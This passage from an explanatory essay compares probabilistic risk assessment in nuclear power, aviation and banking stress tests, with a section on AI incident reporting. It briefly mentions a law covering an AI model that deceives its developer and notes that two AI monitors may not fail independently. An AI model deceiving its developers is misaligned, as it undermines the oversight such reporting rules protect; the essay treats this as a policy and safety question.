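The chance of eight or more would then be about 1 in 700,000, and of even the five that Wheatley and colleagues accept, about 1 in 900. Those calculations treat the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent, which they were not. If Fukushima counts as one accident, alongside Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the chance of three or more accidents is about 4 per cent. The American median is therefore probably too low for the world as a whole, though the evidence is much weaker than a chance of 1 in 700,000 would imply.

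The NRC's median estimate does fit the American record. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years is 17 per cent, and one occurred. From US experience alone, Siu and colleagues put the true rate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,250. The median lies well inside that interval, but an estimate five times lower or ten times higher would also fit, so the record gives the NRC's figure little support.

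The accident counts refute an overall risk estimate for the world's reactors. They do not support Raju's broader conclusion that PRA is a seriously flawed method, because they do not show that a careful assessment would lead engineers to repair the wrong component or rank two designs in the wrong order. The NRC's instructions of January 1979 were about right to treat PRA as more trustworthy for comparing risks than for estimating total risk.

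### Why the smallest probabilities are the least credible

The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) why a very low estimate deserves particular suspicion. Any such estimate depends on an argument, which may contain a wrong theory, an unsuitable model or a plain mistake in the arithmetic. The probability of an accident is therefore

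P(accident) = P(accident if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(accident if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

A risk assessment gives the probability of an accident only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If that probability is tiny, the chance that the argument is flawed can add far more to the overall probability of an accident.

Suppose a serious flaw would mean that a reactor is really no safer than Raju's world average of 1 in 1,900. The table shows how even a small chance of such a flaw changes two published estimates.

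| Published estimate | With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw | With a 1 in 100 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (US median) | 1 in 19,800 | 1 in 18,300 |
| 1 in 1.4 million (EPR) | 1 in 810,000 | 1 in 170,000 |

A 1 in 100 chance of a flaw in the analysis barely changes the American median, but it makes the EPR's risk more than eight times as high. To believe Areva's figure, someone would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the analysts had missed nothing important. Few engineers could justify that much confidence about a complicated machine exposed to earthquakes, floods and human error.

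The chance of a flaw is a guess, but some evidence suggests that it is not negligible. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC report on accident precursors, events at American plants that could have developed into core damage. The plants' assessments had missed 30 per cent of the notable precursors between 2000 and 2010. This shows that gaps are common, though a missing precursor doesn't mean that the total is badly wrong, since many add little to the risk.

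Analysts also overestimate risk. Early assessments relied on expert judgement for how often accidents would begin, and Siu and colleagues report that those estimates were higher than later statistics. But when the estimated probability is tiny, an underestimate can be much larger than an overestimate. Even if the EPR's true risk were zero, Areva would have overstated it by less than one in a million, but it could have understated the risk by hundreds of times that amount if its analysts overlooked a likely route to an accident.

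Published uncertainty ranges do little to solve this problem. In the full assessments of the 1980s, the top of the range was typically about ten times the bottom. Those ranges mostly covered doubt about inputs, such as a pump's failure rate, and left out doubt about the model itself. Siu and colleagues advise readers to remember this when they see results with several significant digits, and Areva's figure of 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ has three.

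### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima

Risk assessments had identified the danger of a complete loss of power for decades before the Fukushima accident, and the plant's owner had once calculated a possible tsunami height close to that of the wave that struck.

By 2009 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was assuming a maximum tsunami of about 6 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. In 2002 a government earthquake committee had estimated a 20 per cent chance of a major tsunami-generating earthquake within 30 years somewhere along the ocean trench off Japan's north-east coast, and about 6 per cent for any particular stretch. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers modelled such an earthquake off Fukushima and calculated that the water could reach 15.7 metres above sea level, while the ground around reactors 1 to 4 was at 10 metres.

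TEPCO's managers doubted the committee's assumptions. They asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and built no new defences in the meantime. The company told the regulator about the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres flooded the site. According to Raju, it disabled all but one of the 13 emergency generators, so having many backups gave almost no protection against a shared cause of failure.

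Waiting was a poor response, although the managers had a point about the uncertainty, because the committee had little evidence for an earthquake on that exact stretch. A 6 per cent chance in 30 years is about 1 in 500 per year. If only one such earthquake in ten would have flooded the reactors, the frequency of flooding would have been 1 in 5,000 per year, twice the international guideline of 1 in 10,000 for core damage from all causes. Some inexpensive protection would have been justified even if the true frequency was much lower.

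In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court rejected claims against the state, partly because a sea wall designed for the tsunami calculated in 2008 would probably not have stopped the real one, which came from a much larger earthquake and a different direction. TEPCO had cheaper options that depended less on predicting the wave exactly, such as watertight doors around the electrical rooms or spare power equipment on higher ground.

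Other plants provide some evidence that power supply was the crucial weakness. In 1999, a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and cut some of its power supplies. No reactor suffered damage, and France upgraded its flood protection rules. The 2011 tsunami also flooded Fukushima Daini, about 10 kilometres south of Daiichi. Wheatley and colleagues say Daini avoided a similar accident through outstanding work by the staff and luck, since a single outside power line survived and kept the control-room instruments working.

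The analysts had therefore listed the right kind of accident but had poor estimates of how often flooding from the sea would cause it. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that methods for tsunamis are less mature than those for faults inside a plant. Better statistics on pumps and valves cannot compensate for that weakness.

### Rules and repairs that assessments prompted

The best evidence for PRA is what people changed because of it. The clearest case is the NRC's 1988 rule on power blackouts, because assessments had identified the danger even though no blackout had caused a meltdown at an American reactor.

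Analysts concentrated on reactors running at full power until a French risk assessment in 1990 found that the risk can be similar when a reactor is shut down or at low power. The NRC responded by commissioning studies of two American plants. Operating experience supports the French finding. Of the events that Wheatley and colleagues judged relevant to core damage, 26 per cent happened when the reactor was starting up, powering down or already cold.

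Some of the changes made rules less strict. PRAs showed that certain requirements for controlling flammable gas would do little in the most dangerous accidents, so the NRC relaxed or removed them for some types of containment. It also gave owners an alternative way to judge how brittle a reactor vessel may become, after new calculations put the risk of cracking much lower than earlier ones had. A regulator with limited staff should drop rules that achieve nothing, but relaxing a rule needs more caution than adding one, because a mistake in the assessment could then lead to an accident rather than just wasted money.

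The NRC manages part of this problem by looking at how much a change alters the estimated risk. It counts an increase in core damage frequency as small if it is below 1 in a million per year. Analysts use nearly the same model before and after the change, so many of the model's errors cancel out. This does not help if the change affects something the model omits. For example, an assessment that ignored floods would show no added risk from moving a generator to the basement.

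PRA also helps the NRC learn from near misses. In its accident precursor programme, which Congress requires, analysts calculate the probability that an actual event would have led to core damage. In the invented reactor described earlier, an ordinary power cut has a 1 in 4,625 chance of damaging the core, because both generators must fail and the crew must fail to restore power in time. If one generator is under repair and the other fails once in 100 attempts, the chance rises to 1 in 500. The NRC uses such figures, among other things, to decide how large an inspection team to send.

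Studying near misses, or precursors, is much better than waiting for meltdowns, because near misses are common enough to reveal patterns. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as another did two years later at Three Mile Island. The international scale for nuclear events, which runs from 0 to 7, is less useful for studying near misses because they can score no higher than 3, even if a major accident was very likely. Wheatley and colleagues found that only the United States published the results of its precursor analyses.

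It is harder to say how much safer all this has made reactors. In the mid-1990s, assessments implied about a 1 in 100 chance per year of core damage somewhere in a fleet of 100 American reactors, and later ones imply about 1 in 200. Siu and colleagues attribute the fall partly to physical improvements and partly to better modelling, which changed the estimates without making reactors safer.

Rose and Sweeting looked at actual incidents and accidents instead. In one data set, the rate fell from about 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010. A smaller one, compiled by the Guardian, showed no clear improvement after the earliest years. Both data sets are incomplete, and neither isolates the effect of PRA. PRA has a good record of changing decisions, but the evidence that it reduced accidents is indirect.

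### Japan's low estimates

After Fukushima, Japan began requiring operators to publish a PRA every five years. In *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the results for 11 Japanese reactors with those for 26 American reactors of the same generation. To make the comparison fair, they considered only accidents that begin inside the plant while it is running, and excluded internal floods where they could.

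The Japanese reactors had an average core damage frequency of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400,000, per year. The American average was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, roughly ten times as high. The individual American figures in the paper give a lower average, about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, but that is still about seven times the Japanese average. Two reactors at Comanche Peak in Texas are within the Japanese range.

Narukawa and colleagues looked for physical reasons. Japanese operators have added emergency facilities since 2011, but an earlier study found that these only halve the estimated risk. Some Japanese reactors switch automatically to a new source of cooling water during an accident, but so do some American ones. The date of the assessment made no clear difference either.

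Part of the gap probably comes from the data and assumptions in the models. Japanese assessments tend to use lower failure rates than American ones for some important components, including emergency generators and pumps, occasionally by a factor of ten. Plants with broadly similar designs are unlikely to differ in safety by as much as the risk estimates suggest, though Japanese equipment may really be more reliable. Narukawa and colleagues did not rerun the models to measure how much each factor mattered.

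A risk estimate that is too low can do harm even if no accident exposes the error, because an operator can use it to show that the plant already meets the safety goal and then has less reason to look for improvements. Narukawa and colleagues warn that PRA could justify the status quo in this way. They cite George Apostolakis, an American engineer and former NRC commissioner, who has described a "10⁻⁶ culture" in Japan, meaning a habit of producing estimates of about one in a million. For many Japanese reactors, the latest estimates are higher than those from 2004 even though the plants have gained safety equipment since then, so the earlier assessments probably underestimated the risk.

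## Failure targets and incident learning in aviation

Aircraft designers aim for any one system failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. That target is a thousand times lower than the one-in-a-million estimates that Apostolakis criticised in Japan. Nobody can confirm such a figure by testing, so airlines and regulators also collect reports of small mishaps from millions of ordinary flights and try to remove the causes before several combine in an accident.

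### Where one in a billion comes from

Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail and rates each failure by its effect. The rating determines how often the failure is allowed to occur.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest tolerated probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
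| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

British regulators worked out the last figure when they were certifying Concorde. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. For Concorde, all the catastrophic system failures together should therefore stay below

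10⁻⁶ × 1/10 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

Analysing every hazard to check that total was impractical. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Both the tenth and the hundred are rough guesses. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each just inside the limit, would have about three times the total allowed. One in a billion per flight hour is also less strict than it sounds for an aircraft type with a large fleet. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they accumulate 375 million hours, and a failure at the limit has a 31 per cent chance of happening at least once. Yet the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable" is a failure that nobody expects in the whole life of all aircraft of that type. The agency does not accept the number alone if experience shows that the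 failure can happen. It has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed under the full set of rules have been acceptably safe.

The most important of the other rules is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, with only narrow exceptions. Designers meet it by duplicating systems. Two independent channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. To rule out a shared weakness like the one at Browns Ferry, engineers check what else is installed in the same part of the aircraft, what a burst tyre or a bird strike could damage all at once, and whether one design or maintenance error could affect both channels.

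### Why testing cannot confirm the figure

By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one per billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure. Ten test aircraft flying day and night would need about 34,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that the average wait for a failure would be 1.1 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000.

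The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli also examined two obvious shortcuts. One is to fix faults as programmers find them and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent per input after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and take a vote among the outputs. Butler and Finelli found no good grounds for assuming that such versions fail independently, and the same problem arises with two AI monitors.

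Certifiers therefore examine how engineers developed the software. The industry standard, DO-178C, has 26 objectives for the least critical of four levels and 71 for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, explain how such checks could support a claim about failures. The checks give certifiers confidence that the software contains no dangerous fault at all, and fault-free software will not fail however long it flies. If p is the probability that it is fault-free, and f is the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight, the probability of n flights without a failure is

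p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

As the number of flights grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. If p is 0.99, the fleet has at least a 99 per cent chance of never having such a failure.

Passengers also need protection in case the software does have a fault. A new type might make 1,000 test flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by the time Rushby and his co-authors wrote. They argue that test flights need to justify only the first six months of service with a small fleet, and that each trouble-free period then justifies the next one with more aircraft.

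This is a believable account of what certifiers do, but the 0.99 would be a judgement. One way the researchers suggested to estimate it was to ask certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail. The argument also holds only if the specification is safe, because fault-free software does whatever its specification requires, and if somebody is willing to ground the fleet after an early failure.

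### Collecting small failures

The world's airlines had one accident for every 760,000 flights in 2025, according to their trade association, IATA (2026). At that rate, an airline that makes 200,000 flights a year would go almost four years between accidents on average, so it would have few to learn from, while minor events happen every day.

Crews know about many of these events but may keep quiet because they could be punished. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and in the late 1990s the FAA began programmes that let pilots, mechanics and others report honest mistakes without punishment. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives an example from 2017, when a crew landed on a taxiway instead of the runway. The pilots said they had seen only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, so the next crew could have made the same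 mistake.

Airlines also download data from routine flights and search it for warning signs, such as approaches that were too fast or too steep. This flight-data monitoring catches events the crew did not notice or report, but it seldom reveals what the pilots were thinking, so analysts need the reports as well. Analysts in a shared US programme that combines both found that terrain-warning systems, which alert pilots when they are too close to the ground, were giving so many false alarms that pilots had begun to discount them. The analysts identified the causes, and reports of false alarms fell after the industry made changes.

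The country where an accident occurs must investigate it. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this, and it can criticise the rules freely because it does not write them. An international convention requires states to complete accident reports, but IATA found that they had completed only 63 per cent of those for accidents from 2019 to 2023. The figure was 81 per cent in Russia and its neighbours and 19 per cent in Africa.

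An airline brings this work together in a safety management system, in which staff apply the usual risk-management cycle to their own operation. An airline that flies in cold places might rate poor de-icing as a high risk, inspect its de-icing fluid suppliers and count how often crews make mistakes. Each airline must also name an executive accountable for safety. The FAA required all scheduled US airlines to have such a system by March 2018, and all 70 met the deadline.

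It is hard to tell whether a particular system works. When nothing happens, nobody knows whether the reason is good processes or good luck, a point that Oster, Strong and Zorn (2013) quote from another researcher in *Analyzing aviation safety*. People can also take a near miss as proof that a fault is harmless, as managers did before both Space Shuttle disasters.

### What made flying safer

Counts of fatal accidents in 2025 differ by source. The table compares IATA's figures with those from ICAO (the United Nations aviation agency) and Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026).

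| Source | Flights covered | Fatal accidents in 2025 | Per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| IATA | Commercial jets and turboprops over 5.7 tonnes | 8 | 0.21 |
| ICAO | Scheduled commercial aeroplanes over 5.7 tonnes | 4 | 0.11 |
| Airbus | Commercial jets for more than 40 passengers | 3 | 0.09 |

Airbus left out the year's deadliest crash, an Air India Boeing 787 that killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified the cause. A single year is therefore a poor guide. Over longer periods, IATA recorded one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. If an average flight lasts two hours, the recent rate is about one fatal accident from any cause per 11 million hours, slightly lower than the Concorde regulators' target for catastrophic system failures alone.

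The best-known claim about what caused such gains concerns the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between government and industry that began in 1997. Its specialists broke accidents into sequences of events, identified more than 450 contributing factors and considered over 900 remedies. They ranked the remedies by likely effect and put 70 into a plan, including terrain warnings, better landing guidance and more crew training. The fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008.

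The FAA attributes the fall to the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", though people sometimes give the team all the credit. The size of the fall depends on the measure. Slides by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team show an 82 per cent drop in the fatal accident rate from 1996 to 2007, using five-year averages. AVweb's *Airlines Show Dramatic Safety Improvement* reports that the New York Times counted a 65 per cent drop over ten years, short of the White House's goal of 80 per cent.

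The team's own forecast suggests that its work was not the only cause of the fall in the accident rate. The team expected the full plan to cut fatality risk by 74 per cent by 2020. By 2007 the accident rate had already fallen further than that, even though 23 of the plan's 70 measures were unfinished. Fatality risk and the accident rate are slightly different measures, but the gap is hard to explain unless something else also reduced accidents.

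Flying was also getting safer where the team had no authority. The statistician Arnold Barnett estimates, according to MIT News, that the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 750,000 in the next decade, then to 1 in 1.3 million, and to 1 in 2.7 million in 1998–2007. The risk roughly halved each decade, so a large part of an 83 per cent fall might have happened without the team. But the accident rate for US jets had levelled out in the 1980s and 1990s, according to *Improving Air Safety* in Issues in Science and Technology. A sharp fall after a long plateau is better evidence that the team's work helped than the same fall during a steady decline.

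Better aircraft made a large difference. Airbus' *Accident Rates* credits modern cockpit displays, flight-management computers and terrain warnings with helping to cut fatal crashes into the ground by 87 per cent between the second and third generations of jets. Fourth-generation jets have computers that stop pilots from exceeding safe limits, and their rate of losses caused by crews losing control in flight is 89 per cent lower than the third generation's. Airbus sells fourth-generation aircraft, and newer jets may fly more often for well-run airlines, so the technology probably deserves somewhat less credit than these figures suggest. Oster and colleagues also credit more reliable engines, flight simulators, better navigation and better weather forecasts.

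Nobody can cleanly separate the effect of risk analysis from these other factors, because they worked together. Terrain-warning systems prevent crashes, but accident investigators showed why airlines needed them, and the safety team made them a priority. Comparing airlines does not isolate the effect either. In 2025, airlines that had passed IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights and the others had 2.55, but well-run airlines are also more likely to pass an audit. The safety team probably brought useful equipment and training into service sooner, but that is a smaller achievement than cutting the risk by 83 per cent.

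### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added a software function called MCAS that moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the airflow. On both flights the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down.

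Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. At that level the FAA tolerates one failure in 100,000 flight hours and does not apply its rule against single failures, so Boeing could use one sensor.

Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and start correcting it within about four seconds. It checked this in a simulator by moving the tail without simulating the faulty sensor. In a real MAX, the false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and misleading speed and altitude alerts. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing later let MCAS move the tail about four times as far, kept the rating, and left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

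The day before the Indonesian crash, the same aircraft had the same fault. With help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, the crew switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. But their written report did not mention the stall warning or how they regained control, so the next crew took off without that information.

After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to deal with a runaway tail stabilizer. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a design change, a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, that would be one crash per 29 million hours, a rate about 35 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Officials let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software because they thought the reminder made the risk temporarily acceptable.

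The reminder relied on pilots to do under pressure what one crew had just failed to do. That made even a few months' delay risky, though it may look tolerable when fifteen crashes are spread over several decades. The Ethiopian pilots switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

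MCAS did what its specification required, so more checks for programming errors would not have prevented either crash. The redesigned version compares two sensors and does not keep reactivating. Under a law Congress passed in 2020, the FAA now emphasises that manufacturers should document how quickly they expect pilots to respond to a failure. Documenting these assumptions makes doubtful ones easier to find, provided a regulator tests them with ordinary pilots and realistic alarms.

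### Incident reporting for AI

The closest counterpart in AI is incident reporting. The EU's code of practice gives developers two days to report a disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

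These duties mostly begin once something has gone badly wrong. California's law is broader in one respect, because it covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. But if the water company's controller misread a gauge and stopped the pumps, and staff restarted them before the hospital noticed, neither set of rules would normally require a report. An airline would treat a comparable event as a valuable warning. Without a report, another water company could have the same fault the following week.

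Public databases fill only part of the gap. The AI Incident Database lists well over 1,000 cases, and the OECD's monitor searches the news for more. Both depend heavily on what journalists notice, so they include many deepfakes and chatbot scandals but few faults that a company caught in time. They also lack a measure of how much AI is used, comparable to the number of flights in aviation, so if reports double in a year, nobody can tell whether AI has become more dangerous, more widely used or more newsworthy. California's emergency office will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027.

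AI also has no equivalent of the NTSB, which has the staff and legal power to obtain a company's records after an accident and publish the cause. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers follow aviation's example of detailed documentation and outside checks. Investigators would need at least a record of which version of the model was running, what instructions it received and what it did, much as air accident investigators need a flight recorder. Without a blueprint of how the model works, such a record would not fully explain the model's behaviour.

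Employees and companies would also need a safe way to report near misses. California protects some whistleblowers from retaliation, but that isn't a routine system for engineers to admit mistakes without risking their jobs. Companies may fear that their reports will help a rival, an attacker or someone suing them. Pilots were similarly afraid to report to the FAA, which could take away their licences, so NASA, which had no power to punish them, received the reports and removed the names. Governments could give a similar job for AI to a body that neither regulates the companies nor competes with them.

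## Stress tests and loss models in finance and insurance

Airlines study small mishaps because many have the same causes as crashes. Banks have similarly tried to estimate how bad a rare day could be from their losses on ordinary days. Market prices change every few seconds, so banks have far more data than airlines or nuclear operators. Finance is therefore a good test of how much plentiful data helps with rare disasters.

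### Value at risk

Value at risk is the loss that a bank should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. A bank with a one-day value at risk of $10 million at the 99 per cent level would expect to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in 100, or two or three days in a year of about 250 trading days.

Banks commonly calculate value at risk by applying the price changes from each of the last 500 trading days to their present holdings and ranking the results. The value at risk is roughly the fifth-worst loss, because one per cent of 500 is five. If those 500 days were calm, the figure will be low even if the holdings are dangerous.

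Value at risk also doesn't measure how much the bank could lose on the two or three bad days. One bank might lose $11 million on each. Another, which has sold its customers protection against a market crash, might lose $2 billion on one of them, and both would report the same value at risk of $10 million. In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, decided to replace value at risk in its trading rules with expected shortfall, the average loss on the days beyond the threshold. Expected shortfall would be higher for the second bank, but only if the data include a crash.

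Banks can at least count how often their losses exceed the figure, but a year of daily data is a weak check even on the frequency of moderately bad days. Under the Basel rules, a model with four or fewer excesses in 250 days falls into the best of three categories. A bank whose losses exceeded the figure on 2 per cent of days, twice as often as it claims, would still have a 44 per cent chance of landing in that category.

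In August 2007 David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's finance chief, said the bank was seeing price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. On a bell curve, even a loss of seven standard deviations would occur about once in three billion years of trading. The sensible conclusion was that the model was wrong, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg would expect whenever a model gives so low a probability.

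### From a scenario to a bank's capital

In a stress test, analysts choose a bad event and calculate its effects, much as engineers do in a deterministic check on a reactor. *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2012) divides any such test into four parts: the bank's loans and other exposures, the scenario, a model that turns the scenario into losses, and a measure of the result.

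The usual measure is the capital ratio, which is a bank's capital divided by its assets, with safer assets counting for less. Capital is the part of the bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, tested 32 large banks this year, and its calculation went roughly as follows.

1. Scenario. The Fed imagined a severe global recession with trouble in property and corporate debt.
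2. Economy. It turned this into a path for the main economic variables. Unemployment rises by 5.5 points to 10 per cent, house prices fall by 30 per cent, commercial property by 39 per cent and shares by 58 per cent.
3. Losses. The Fed's models estimate a loss rate for each kind of loan. Banks lose 17.1 per cent of their credit-card lending, or $203 billion, but only 1.5 per cent of ordinary mortgages, or $22.5 billion. Losses of all kinds reach $708 billion.
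4. Income. Over the same nine quarters the banks earn $719 billion before losses. After the Fed subtracts the money they must set aside for bad loans and their other losses, $1.2 billion is left.
5. Capital. The ratio falls from 12.8 per cent to 11.2 per cent, then recovers to 12.7 per cent. The legal minimum is 4.5 per cent.

The low point comes in the fourth quarter, before the banks have earned enough to make up for their losses. Results also differ widely between banks. In the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*, First Citizens of North Carolina earns $6.5 billion before losses and loses $14.7 billion. Its capital ratio falls from 11.2 to 6.7 per cent, the lowest of the 32 banks.

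Since 2020 the Fed has normally used each bank's result to set its capital requirement. A bank must hold the 4.5 per cent minimum plus a buffer equal to its projected fall and a year of planned dividends. The buffer must be at least 2.5 per cent. First Citizens' ratio was projected to fall by 4.5 points, so it would need at least 9 per cent before planned dividends are added. This requirement makes the test much more powerful than most of the methods described so far, because a bad result costs a bank money even if its managers disagree with the scenario.

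A reverse stress test starts from the bank's failure and works back to what could cause it, as a fault tree does from its top event. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and owns $100 billion of long-term government bonds. When interest rates rise by one percentage point, such bonds lose roughly 8 per cent of their value, because investors can get a better return on new ones. A rise of 1.25 points would therefore wipe out the bank's capital if it had to sell the bonds. The managers can work this out without estimating any probabilities. They can then ask whether rates could rise that much and what might force a sale, such as customers withdrawing their deposits.

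### The record before 2008

Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used stress tests widely in the years before the financial crisis. In *Macro stress tests and crises* (December 2009), Alfaro and Drehmann asked why so few of those tests had found anything wrong. More than a third of the 30 countries they studied had published results through the IMF between 2005 and mid-2007, and the overwhelming majority had concluded that their banks could survive very severe shocks.

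Alfaro and Drehmann reconstructed a simple stress test for each of 43 banking crises since 1974. They modeled each country's economic growth from its past growth, using only data from before the crisis. They took the model's worst previous forecasting error as the shock, applied it a year before the crisis began, and compared the resulting fall in growth with the actual fall.

| Crises | Number | Rebuilt tests milder than the real fall |
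|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 67% |
| Before 2007 | 32 | 56% |
| 2007–08 | 11 | 100% |
| After three years of growth above 2% | 29 | 83% |
| After three years of growth below 2% | 14 | 36% |

The last two rows show that a repeat of an economy's worst past shock was usually severe enough when the economy was already weak, but seldom after a boom. The tests were therefore most misleading after booms, when bankers and regulators had the least reason to worry.

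These figures do not give a failure rate for real stress tests. The rebuilt tests measured the fall in growth rather than bank losses, and they used far fewer variables than real models do. The sample also contains only crises, so an unreasonably pessimistic test would have scored perfectly. But a more complicated model would probably not have solved the main problem, which is that people behave differently in a crisis. In 28 of the 43 cases, the statistical relationships in the model broke down around the time the crisis began.

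Testers also have to persuade others that a scenario could happen. Before August 2007, banks charged each other 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points more than a nearly risk-free rate for three-month loans. The gap later rose above 3 points. Alfaro and Drehmann say that anyone who had used such a figure in a test beforehand would have failed to convince people that it was plausible. The common rule that scenarios should be "severe yet plausible" can therefore exclude the events that matter most.

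On 19 August 2008 the IMF wrote of Iceland's banks that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient", a sentence that Borio and his co-authors quote at the head of their paper. Seven weeks later the country's three largest banks collapsed within days of each other. They had borrowed heavily abroad and could not replace the loans when foreign lenders withdrew. A bank can fail this way even if it has passed a test of loan losses.

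The United States had already tied one stress test to capital requirements, for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee mortgages. Both passed the test for years, and in September 2008 the government had to take control of them. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found three main faults. The regulator never re-estimated its model of mortgage defaults, so the numbers in it stayed the same for almost a decade. The regulator also assumed too mild a fall in house prices. And although the test covered ten years, it left out any new mortgages the companies would buy or guarantee in that time. Outdated numbers are an even bigger problem for models of AI risk, because AI changes much faster than the mortgage market.

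The third omission was deliberate. In 2002 Congress's auditors advised against including future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative. But leaving them out was also an assumption, and a worse one, because more than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, near the peak of the bubble. Frame and his co-authors calculate that a better model, assuming a steeper fall in house prices, would have shown a shortage of capital almost two years before the rescue. They admit that acting on the warning could have worsened the crisis. But if the housing bust had also come two years earlier, the companies could have survived it, because they had enough capital to cover ten years of losses on the loans they held in 2006.

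### The 2009 tests and what followed

Borio and colleagues conclude that stress tests give poor early warning in calm times but can be very useful during a crisis. By then everyone can see which loans are in trouble, and nobody dismisses a bad scenario as fanciful.

The American tests of 2009 are the best example. Investors did not know which banks were solvent, so they distrusted all of them. The authorities tested the 19 largest banks and published the results bank by bank on 7 May. Ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total, and had six months to raise it. The Treasury promised to supply whatever they could not get from private investors, and almost all of them managed without that money.

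The scenario was severe enough for a pass to be meaningful. It assumed average unemployment of 8.9 per cent in 2009 and 10.3 per cent in 2010, and the actual figures were 9.3 and 9.6 per cent. The promise of public money probably mattered as much as the scenario, because it allowed regulators to report a bank's shortfall without starting a run on it. The Fed was also lending heavily and the economy was starting to recover, so the tests were only part of the reason confidence returned.

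European regulators had less success. Ireland's two largest banks passed a stress test in July 2010, four months before the country needed an international rescue. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed in July 2011 and needed a bailout that October. Neither test included a default by a euro-area government, which investors feared most. Lenders to the Greek government took heavy losses in 2012.

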